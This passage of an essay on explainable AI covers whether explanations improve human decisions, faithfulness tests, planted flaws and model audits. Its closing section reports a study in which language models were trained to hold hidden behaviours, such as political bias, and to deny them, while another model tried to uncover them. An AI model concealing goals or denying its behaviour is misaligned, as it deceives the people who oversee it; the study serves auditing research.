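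The sports-car example also supports the other side, because the penalty would probably be hard to find without reading the program. Suppose half of all patients normally receive an organ within a year, and the penalty lowers this to 45% for drivers of red sports cars. An auditor with only outcome data would need nearly 1,600 such drivers, and the same number of other patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

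A track record is also limited evidence about rare failures. If a system has made no serious error in 1,000 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330, at 95% confidence. Under new conditions, the record may not apply at all, but someone who knows what the model relies on can at least ask whether that has changed.

The hospital model relied on priests' visits and transfers of consent to the next of kin, which don't cause death but are signs that people at the bedside already expect it. Shah thinks clinicians should trust the model anyway, because all they need to know before calling the family is that nine of the last ten such predictions were right.

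He is right that the explanation gives no reason to doubt those predictions, but the record is short. Nine correct predictions out of ten are compatible with a long-run rate from about 60% to 98%, and the figure leaves out the deaths that the model missed. The explanation also shows that the model relies on other people's expectations, so it may add little for patients whom nobody is worried about, and it would probably raise false alarms if the priest began to visit everyone. It might therefore be reasonable to trust the model for calling families but not as an early warning.

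Shah thinks the law should require a causal explanation when software automatically denies people loans, jobs or bail, to make sure the decisions are fair. He does not extend his argument to these cases.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reviews several arguments against requiring explanations and finds none of them decisive. One, from the philosopher Alex London, compares AI to drugs such as aspirin, which doctors may prescribe without being able to explain how they work. Buijsman replies that aspirin is a treatment, whereas a diagnostic model makes or supports a decision, and doctors can usually give reasons for their decisions, including the decision to prescribe a drug they cannot explain. He concedes that what people value in a doctor may still be the record of good decisions.

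Scott Robbins argues that an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that they could write those into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often judge a decision without being able to write down the rules for it, as when they recognise good driving. Babic and colleagues add that people may know which factors should count but not how much. A lender may be sure that missed payments matter and still need data from old loans to arrive at the figure of 0.20.

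Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma raise a regress problem. If we use a tool to explain an opaque model, we then need a reason to trust the tool. Buijsman thinks the regress stops because some tools correctly describe part of a model's behaviour. For instance, anyone can confirm a counterfactual by running the model on the changed inputs.

In the loan example, understanding the formula would not have exposed its error, because adding 0.45 for a new job looks sensible. Only the outcomes showed that this was too harsh on people like the applicant. But knowing that time in the job was an input made it an obvious thing to check. A good record can therefore be enough to trust a model on familiar cases, but trusting it on unfamiliar ones requires either some understanding of the model or a new test.

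### Whether showing the evidence helps

Even sound evidence helps a loan officer only if it changes what she does. Ferrario and Loi discuss a definition on which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so people should rely more on better predictions. One way to measure this is the acceptance gap, the share of right predictions that people accept minus the share of wrong predictions they accept, which is zero for somebody who accepts everything.

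Recent attempts to improve reliance by displaying confidence have mostly had weak results. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no uncertainty information accepted 83% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones, a gap of 31 points. Highlighting the words about which the model was unsure raised acceptance to 89% and 57%, so the gap barely changed. With an uncertainty score for each reasoning step, the gap was 30 points, and people searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%. The scores seem to have replaced some of this checking without making up for it. No version significantly changed how many questions people got right. The uncertainty figures came from the language model itself, and such figures often understate uncertainty, so better ones might have helped more.

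Cohen and colleagues found that showing people the probability of each possible answer gave no significant gain over showing the AI answer alone, either on the puzzles or on questions from the American law-school entrance test. With 20 people per condition, they could have missed a moderate benefit. The probabilities did contain useful information. People who saw them solved 60.5% of the puzzles, but the score rose to 69.5% when the researchers afterwards applied a rule that accepted the AI answer if its probability was well above that of the next most likely answer, and otherwise kept the person's own answer.

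Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found that showing people confidence levels improved their accuracy on questions about meals for diabetics. A chart of past performance had a weaker effect, which could have been chance (p = 0.092). Each version had only 18 users. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions after the researchers adjusted calibrated scores for the way people misjudge probabilities, but the adjusted scores no longer match how often the outcome occurs.

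The evidence for track records is thinner. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding a forecast's past performance to the display did not significantly raise schedulers' confidence or trust. Their confidence was also a poor guide to how well they did. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in Britain examples of good predictions, bad ones or both before asking them to rate an AI system's judgments of skin lesions. The examples did not significantly affect how closely the ratings matched the system's actual performance. A warning that small changes to a photograph could greatly alter the prediction had a small and inconsistent effect. The match did not improve over 15 cases, perhaps because nobody told the participants which predictions were right.

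People can learn when somebody does tell them. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI system was right about which colour of moving dots was more common. The colours were in fact equally common, so the only useful clue was the system's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a simple equation:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

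Two numbers describe a person's trust: b is their general trust in the system, and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each case, the person learns the truth and adjusts both numbers in proportion to how surprising it was. Over 50 cases with an overconfident system, people went from being right 55% of the time in the first ten to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

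*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that, even with medical training, physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. The participants did not know whether anyone had validated the system, and the researchers suspect that the participants assumed someone had.

A loan officer is in a worse position than Li and Steyvers's participants because she learns only years later, if at all, whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether the people she refused would have. She is therefore unlikely to discover for herself that a score of 0.26 is too high for applicants new in their jobs. The lender, which has the records, should correct the score before she sees it.

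## Testing whether an explanation informs users or only persuades them

After correcting its scores, the lender has to decide what else to show the loan officer. A chart of how much each input affected a prediction might help her notice when the formula is wrong. Or it might only make the formula look competent, so that she accepts more of its predictions, right or wrong. Her overall acceptance rate could rise either way, so the lender has to measure acceptance separately for right and wrong predictions.

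### How the test works

The test requires predictions that are clearly right or wrong. A score of 0.26 can't be clearly right or wrong for a single borrower, so suppose the software turns each score into a label, "lend" or "refuse". The label is right if a borrower marked "lend" repaid or a borrower marked "refuse" defaulted. The lender can use loans it made before it had a cut-off, because it knows whether those borrowers repaid, including the ones it would now refuse.

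It then randomly divides its officers into two groups. Both groups see the same applications and labels, but only one also sees the explanations. Nobody tells the officers which labels are wrong. Separate groups are safer than showing every officer both versions, because an officer may remember what she learned from the explanations.

Suppose the labels are right for 80 of the 100 loans, and the officers' decisions average out as follows.

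| | Label alone | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 68 (85%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
| Acceptance gap | 25 points | 5 points |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 78 |
| Labels accepted in total | 80 | 94 |
| Wrong share of accepted labels | 15% | 19% |

The officers made two more correct decisions with the explanations, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would keep the explanations. But the officers caught only 2 of the 20 mistakes with explanations, compared with 8 without them. An officer who accepted every label without opening the file would have made 80 correct decisions, more than either group, and the explanations mostly moved officers closer to doing that.

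The count of correct decisions also leaves out the cost of each mistake, and a bad loan costs this lender four times what a good one earns. If the 14 extra labels that officers accepted were all "lend", the 8 right ones earn the profit from 8 good loans and the 6 wrong ones lose as much as 24 good loans earn. If all 14 were "refuse", the lender avoids losses equal to the profit from 32 good loans and gives up the profit from 6. The lender should break the results down by label before it decides anything.

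The acceptance gap also has weaknesses. An officer who accepted 24 of the right labels and none of the wrong ones would have a gap of 30 points, better than either group's, but would make only 44 correct decisions. The gap also tends to shrink as people accept nearly every label, even if they can tell right labels from wrong ones as well as before. Comparing odds avoids the second problem. Without explanations, the odds of accepting a right label were 3.8 times the odds of accepting a wrong one. With explanations they were 2.1 times, so the officers in this example did get worse at telling the labels apart.

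A small trial could easily produce such a result by chance, mainly because it contains so few wrong labels. With 100 independent decisions in each group, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard deviation of about 14 points from chance alone, so a fall of 20 points would be weak evidence. With 400 decisions in each group, the standard deviation would be about 7 points. A real trial would need more than 400 decisions in each group because decisions by the same officer tend to resemble each other.

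### Why ratings and agreement cannot replace it

Counting how often officers accept the labels would be easier, and in the example this count rises from 80 to 94. But officers who accepted all 80 right labels and 14 wrong ones would also have accepted 94, with 86 correct decisions and a gap of 30 points. Because the count is the same for these officers and the ones in the table, it can't be used to tell them apart.

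Asking people whether they like an explanation is an even worse test, since their answers may not match what they do. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether beer reviews were positive, with a model's help. Of those who saw explanations written by an expert, 53% found them useful, compared with 38% of those who saw comparable ones generated by software. But the expert's explanations did not significantly improve their decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites an experiment in which, when the model was wrong, people did best with the displays they liked and trusted least.

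Reported trust may also fail to match how people use a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on flat prices in which people were more confident in a simple model whose workings they could see than in a more complicated one whose workings they could not, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Yet the prices they estimated were equally close to both models' predictions. Even if trust ratings matched behaviour perfectly, they would not show whether the predictions deserved that trust.

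Designers can still use ratings to learn whether people find a display confusing or would refuse to use it. To assess the quality of decisions, Cohen and colleagues recommend measuring performance and error recovery, which is how often people correct the system's mistakes. In the invented trial, error recovery falls from 40% to 10%.

### A model that failed every Black man

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) shows how far a display can raise acceptance without telling people anything useful about the model. The researchers deliberately built a terrible model to predict whether law graduates will pass the American bar exam. Its only rule is that Black men fail and everybody else passes. On records of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it is right 93.7% of the time, while predicting a pass for everyone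 would have been right 94.8% of the time.

"Trust junk" is material in an explanation that raises trust without helping anyone judge whether the model deserves it. The researchers recruited people online, kept the 83 who passed an attention check, and had each of them judge whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the model's prediction, but the amount of junk varied:

- 28 people saw the candidate's profile and a note on the model's origins, which named a prestigious university.
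- 27 also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- 28 saw all of this plus charts of where the candidate's grades and other features stood among all candidates, and short profiles of three similar people.

All of the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model's predictions depended only on race and gender. For the three similar people, the researchers showed the real exam results but not the model's predictions. Including those predictions would have made it easier to see that the model predicts every Black man will fail.

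People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also wrongly followed it more often, in 89.3% of errors compared with 75.3%, although the paper does not make clear whether these are the model's errors or the participants'. They were more satisfied with the explanation, and they reported more trust than people with the sparsest display (25.3 compared with 16.8 on the researchers' scale). Of the 28 people with the sparsest display, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender in their comments, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule, and only three people worked out part of it.

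The evidence on fairness is weaker. People who saw the sparsest display rated the model's treatment of race at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in both other groups. The differences on gender, overall bias and ethics could have been due to chance.

With fewer than 30 people in each group and only eight candidates, the exact percentages are uncertain. The fullest display added the charts and the similar candidates together, so the study cannot show which of them persuaded people. Correll and colleagues also do not report how often each group accepted right predictions, so the acceptance gap is unknown. No group saw an explanation that described the model faithfully. A feature attribution with race and gender at the top and zeros for everything else would probably have shown people at once what the model relied on. The study is therefore evidence against padding an explanation with true but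 irrelevant facts, but it does not show how well people would have used a relevant explanation.

### Empty reasons

The suspicion that explanations can work without any content predates explainable AI and goes back to the copier experiment that Weller used as a warning. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) ran the experiment at a university in New York and reported it in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. Weller's figures, 60% agreement without a reason and 93% with an empty one, are for small favours, where the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine.

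Weller does not mention the large favours, where the person asking had more pages. Silicon Canals, a news site, gives those figures too. For these favours, 24% of people agreed when given no reason, 24% when given the empty reason, and 42% when given the real reason, being in a rush. So the empty reason made no difference when the request took more of people's time.

The experiment involved 120 people across six combinations of favour and reason, about 20 in each, so even the difference between 24% and 42% could be chance. Researchers have cited it more than 1,500 times, but a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), questions how they interpret it and whether anyone has replicated it.

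*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises the idea behind the experiment as being that people notice when a reason is missing but examine its content only if something prompts them to. If that is right, an empty explanation would probably not satisfy the refused applicant, who has a loan at stake. It is more likely to satisfy the loan officer, because accepting one more label in a busy week takes her little effort, much like granting the small favour.

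Psychologists call empty explanations placebic, after the placebo in drug trials. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested software that recommends meals, giving 30 people no explanation, an empty one or a real one. People reported about as much trust with the empty explanations as with the real ones. With so few people, only a large difference would have shown up.

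However, false explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw plausible explanations that had little to do with how the AI system reached its prediction were less likely to follow the system than those who saw no explanation. Most people have opinions about pop songs, and the participants tended to go with their own.

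The lender could add the placebo to its trial by showing a third group of officers a sentence such as "This label is based on the details in the application." If this group accepts as many right labels and as many wrong labels as the officers who see the real explanation, the content of that explanation is making no difference.

### When people can see the whole formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the complete workings of a simple model, a much better explanation than empty explanations or trust junk. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a weighted sum much like the loan formula. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat.

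People who could see the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output for a new flat, so they had learned how the model worked. But they did not follow its predictions for ordinary flats significantly more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because on average it was more accurate than they were.

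Participants then estimated the price of a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it added money for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Everyone's estimates were too high, but people who could see the formula's weights corrected its price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices at a tenth of the original level, had the same result.

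In the Stanford HAI article, Shah takes this to mean that explanations can create too much trust and that black boxes might keep people wary. The other two experiments suggest a different cause. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, the original difference returned but nearly disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers had probably distracted people from the flat itself.

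If so, the lender could keep officers alert without hiding its formula. It could ask an officer for her own view of an application before showing her the label, and flag applicants who differ from past borrowers. The researchers also suggest showing the weights only when she asks for them, but they did not test this.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Before 2020, several experiments had found that people make better decisions when a model's predictions come with explanations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of them, the model alone did better than people using it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. When a model is that much better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its predictions will improve their results, even an explanation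 with no useful information.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the American law-school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the display also highlighted the words behind the model's answer, accuracy was 88%. In all three tasks, no explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the answer and confidence.

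Explanations generally raised people's accuracy when the model was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the test questions, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, highlighting helped people catch the model's mistakes, possibly because most of those mistakes were obvious anyway. The researchers also tried explaining both answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, since those who doubted its answer did not always know the right one.

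Language models can now write a fluent case for any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed participants' accuracy. The neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often, while the extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them overdone.

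An analysis that Marusich and colleagues had not planned in advance suggests that much of the extra acceptance went to wrong predictions. If that holds up, the explanations narrowed the acceptance gap. Newer models may write differently, though the researchers compared their texts with newer ones and did not expect very different results. (A 2026 study of reasoning traces, covered in a later section, concerns the reasoning that models now display.)

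Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 33 studies. People who had predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the predictions alone. On the beer reviews, where people's scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a point.

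Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The benefit was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, and the low-risk figure was not significantly different from zero. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. These averages measure only how often people decided correctly, so a benefit of 0.09 could come from people catching more of the model's mistakes or from accepting more predictions made by a good model.

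### Experiments in which explanations helped

Some explanations help people tell good answers from bad ones. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two answers to the same question, one based on relevant documents and one of lower quality, and asked which they trusted more. Then they added truthful notes and asked again. Some notes listed the passages behind an answer, and others warned that an answer had no traceable source or covered only one side of the topic. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing the notes and in 165 afterwards.

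Unlike the persuasive texts, which supported whatever answer the system had given, these notes supported the good answers and counted against the bad ones, so they gave people information that the answers alone did not. The result still needs to be replicated, because only 21 people took part and six of them supplied 60% of the judgments. The study also measured which answer people trusted, but not any decision based on it. Someone also has to produce such notes, and Łajewska and Balog could make theirs truthful because they knew in advance which answers were poor.

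Showing similar past cases has also worked at least once. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that tested two forms of explanation on one task with data in tables and one with text. Only similar cases improved overall accuracy on either task. In principle, an officer who sees how the most similar past borrowers turned out can notice when those outcomes contradict the label. But the display that persuaded people to follow the bar-exam model also included similar cases, and Haag found no reliable benefit from examples across studies, so the lender would have to test its own version.

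### When persuasion is legitimate

People also reject predictions they should accept. In the invented trial, officers without explanations rejected 20 labels, 12 of which were right. Shah's hospital staff might likewise ignore accurate forecasts because of the priest's visits. It seems reasonable to want to change their minds. Herman asks when manipulating an explanation to persuade users becomes unethical, but does not answer the question.

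Before trying to persuade anyone, the lender should show that the predictions people resist deserve more acceptance than they get. Its original formula would fail this requirement. Officers who overruled a "refuse" label for somebody with a score of 0.26 and a new job would usually have been right, because only 15% of such borrowers defaulted. Persuading those officers to trust the formula would have lost the lender money and denied the applicants loans.

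The lender also has to use the trial to show that the extra acceptance does more good than harm. Suppose the explanations had raised acceptance of right labels from 68 to 76 and left acceptance of wrong ones at 12. The officers would have made 84 correct decisions, more than the formula alone, and there would be little to object to. In the actual example, they accepted six more wrong labels, and whether that is tolerable depends on the costs.

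Explanations also differ in how they persuade. A record of right and wrong predictions in similar cases can give an officer a reason to change her mind. A prestigious university's name or a page of irrelevant charts may also persuade her, but only as long as she doesn't ask what it has to do with this applicant. One test is whether she would object if she learned why the lender chose to show her this material and what it left out. The hospital could pass this test by presenting the forecasts' record first, as Shah suggests, while still letting staff find out about the priest's visits.

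Some lenders may find that officers make the most correct decisions when they accept every label. Persuading officers to do so would still be the wrong remedy, because customers and regulators would believe that a person had reviewed each case when nobody really had. The lender could instead say openly that the formula decides, and have officers check the files for errors, which they can do well. Bansal and colleagues raise the same concern about persuasion in medicine, where a doctor may need to make the decision for moral or legal reasons and explanations might simply soothe her into agreeing.

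None of these arguments applies to persuading the applicant. She doesn't decide whether to rely on the score, so the formula's accuracy is no reason for the lender to make her feel better about it. A soothing letter might only stop her from checking her file for errors.

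## Showing how the model works and where it fails

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that it refused her because of her debts and her missed payment. Both count against her in the formula, and people expect a lender to care about both. A loan officer who checked the letter would probably approve it.

Under the formula, however, a clean payment record alone would still have left her refused, at 0.22. A year in her job would have got her the loan, at 0.18, but the letter doesn't mention her job. If she relied on the letter, she might struggle to cut her debt ratio from 44 to 32 when she only had to wait seven months.

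### Why sounding right is not evidence

The letter is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility. People cannot tell whether an explanation is accurate unless they already know how the model reached its prediction, in which case they would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with reasons written by people has the same weakness, because those reasons show how a person would do the task, and the model may do it differently, especially when it makes a mistake.

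An explanation method could agree with people's intuition every time by ignoring the model and returning what they expect. A faithful method would contradict their intuition whenever the model relied on something silly, which is when people most need to know. Researchers who choose methods by how people respond will therefore tend to choose the wrong ones, as Herman warned. Freiesleben and König describe this as fitting explanations to human intuition instead of to the model.

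Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon accept more right predictions and fewer wrong ones, so the acceptance gap would widen even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. The lender's trial with its loan officers could not detect this problem.

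Intuition becomes useful once other evidence shows that an explanation is faithful. People can then ask whether what the model does makes sense.

### Changing the inputs

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the inputs it cites and watch the output. The scores of 0.22 and 0.18 above come from this test, which also works on models whose inner workings nobody can read. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model. Asked about a short program, the model gave the wrong range for the random numbers a function would return in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use "max" as a maximum. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. This is good evidence that the names caused the error, though it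 does not show what happened inside the model.

Removing an input such as the debt ratio is harder than changing it, because the formula still needs a value for it. The table shows how many points each fact about the applicant adds to her total z, depending on what value the lender substitutes for that fact.

| Replacement | Debt ratio of 44 | One missed payment | New job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The averages of past applicants | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
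| An applicant with a ratio of 30, no missed payments and a longer job | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Zero for every input | 1.32 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Every input reduced by one | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Her debts are the main factor if the lender compares her with the average applicant, but her new job is if it compares her with the applicant in the second row. All of these numbers are correct, so "Your debts were the main factor" is neither true nor false until the lender says what it is comparing her with.

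*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field, concludes that every attribution method involves such choices, and recommends that researchers report them. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between different methods' rankings of the same inputs was below 0.5. Some of those methods may have been inaccurate, but two accurate methods can also disagree because they make different comparisons.

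The same choice can decide which method scores best in a test. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 methods that mark the important parts of a photograph, by replacing the pixels each method rated highest and measuring how fast the model's confidence fell. The ranking of the methods changed a lot depending on whether the replacement was noise, a single colour or something else. The paper also proved that this happens with a model as simple as a weighted sum. Replacing inputs with zero favours methods that multiply each weight by the input's value, which would rank the loan applicant's debt first, whereas adding random noise favours methods that use only the weights, which would rank it last.

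Replacement can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a model becomes less confident about a photograph with a large grey hole, the cause may be the missing pixels or the strangeness of the picture. Freiesleben and König compare questioning a model about such cases to asking a five-year-old about algebraic topology. Some researchers run the test in reverse, starting from a blank image and adding the important pixels first. Picard and colleagues found that this gives steadier rankings, but that 80% of a method's score comes from images that still look very unlike real photographs. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that explanations tuned for the reversed test kept their high scores even after the researchers disabled the internal features behind the original prediction, evidently because the model could reach the same answer in another way.

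Testing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has been bankrupt or has an unpaid court judgment. If an applicant has both, removing only one doesn't change the decision, so a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered.

### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of a model should depend on the model. To check this, researchers replace the fitted weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the heat map for a photograph looks much the same afterwards, it must have come mostly from the photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) points out that a method with this flaw cannot help debug a model, and that many methods for explaining image classifiers fail the test. Researchers can also retrain the model on shuffled labels, so that it learns nothing true about the pictures.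 According to *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a method whose heat maps barely change after this is probably closer to an edge detector than to an explanation of the model's decisions.

If the lender's staff wrote their letters from the applicant's file alone, the test would show that the letters mention debts and missed payments whatever the model's weights are.

However, failing the test does not always count against the method. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) objects that a partly scrambled model may still make meaningful predictions, so a similar explanation might be correct. Passing the test proves even less, because an attribution with every sign reversed would also change whenever the weights did, yet it would be wrong about every input.

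### Predicting what the model will do

People who understand how a model works should be able to predict its output for new cases, and Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing explanations this way. In the loan example, the lender could show someone the letter and ask what would happen to an otherwise identical applicant with 13 months in her job. Since the letter mentions only debt and the missed payment, the person would naturally answer that the lender would refuse her too, but the formula would approve her. The experiment with New York flats used the same test, and people who could see a two-input formula predicted its output best.

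A test of whether an explanation helps people predict a model's outputs needs a control group that doesn't see the explanation, because people can guess many outputs from common sense. For example, most people would expect an applicant with enormous debts to get a bad score. The most useful test cases are those where the model does something people would not expect.

People can correctly predict a model's output without knowing how the model calculates it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests based on such predictions assume that two models that always give the same answers also use the same reasoning process. Zhou and Danks's program for x² − y² is a counterexample, because it can reach the same answer in two ways.

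### Planting a flaw

None of these tests compares an explanation with a known right answer. They rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary between tasks and models. Researchers can create a known right answer by building a flaw into a model, then check whether people or software find it.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model learned to predict "wolf" whenever an image had snow or a light background. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw which parts of each image had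 led to the prediction, only 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The students answered the same questions twice, with no control group, so some may have worked out the answer by thinking longer. All of them saw a bad model, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would also have lowered trust in a good one.

Another of the paper's experiments did include a better model. Two classifiers labelled texts as being about Christianity or atheism. The first correctly labelled 94.0% of held-back posts from internet discussion groups, but relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many such words from the training data, correctly labelled 88.6%. On web pages from other sources, the first was right 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%. People who compared explanations of the two models' predictions were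 good at picking the second, whereas anyone who went by accuracy on the held-back posts would have picked the first.

### The asthma rule

The best-known flaw exposed by an explanation arose unintentionally in an American project in the mid-1990s. The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk of death.

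*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. A hospital that followed the model might have sent them home without that care.

Testing the models on held-back patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. The neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of data, they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers could not see whether the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, but assumed they had. They knew several ways to correct it, but did not know what else the networks might have learned, such as that pregnancy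 lowers the risk. They therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got faster or more intensive treatment. The researchers could delete any of these terms from the model.

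Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. The lender's weight for a new job would not have stood out in the same way. A faithful explanation mainly helps people find the errors that look wrong to them.

### Letting a language model do the audit

Language models can now search for such flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models, ranging from logistic regressions to neural networks, on data from a large trial of stroke patients. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of these models. They reversed the effect of a known risk factor, lowered the predicted risk for one group of patients, or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without seeing inside it, by inventing patients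 and examining the model's predictions for them.

The model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. The three failures all involved the same flaw, the smallest of the reversals. However, the prompt had named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script the researchers wrote for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. The result does not show how well the model would do without being told what kinds of flaw to look for.

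The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of these described something the model really did, but only to a very small degree. About 15% of the checkable reports matched nothing the researchers could find. Models without a planted flaw received an average of 17 reports per audit, compared with 10 for flawed models. A lender that used such an auditor would have to test each reported problem on its formula, which a program can do.

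Liu and Yang also asked which relationships in the models a doctor would not expect. Of the 601 that Astra listed for the unaltered models, only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. Even a correct description of a model may therefore describe only noise that the model has learned.

### Hidden behaviour in large models

A language model can go wrong in more ways than an auditor could list. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained it not to admit this. A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers counted an investigation as a success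 if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time by conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used another model to write the openings of many different texts, which the target then continued without the usual chat format. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator would probably do better.

Tools that work on the inside of the model helped less. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks these lists into recurring patterns, which researchers label with topics such as "AI governance". An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Other tools alter the activations to push the model towards honesty or confession. Across five of these internal tools, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%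 on the versions that were easiest to audit. On the versions with stronger training against confessing, it fell by three to four percentage points.

A single tool sometimes made a large difference. The investigator found one version's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with the tool that writes openings. Tools could also mislead the investigator. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and it wasted time following these up.

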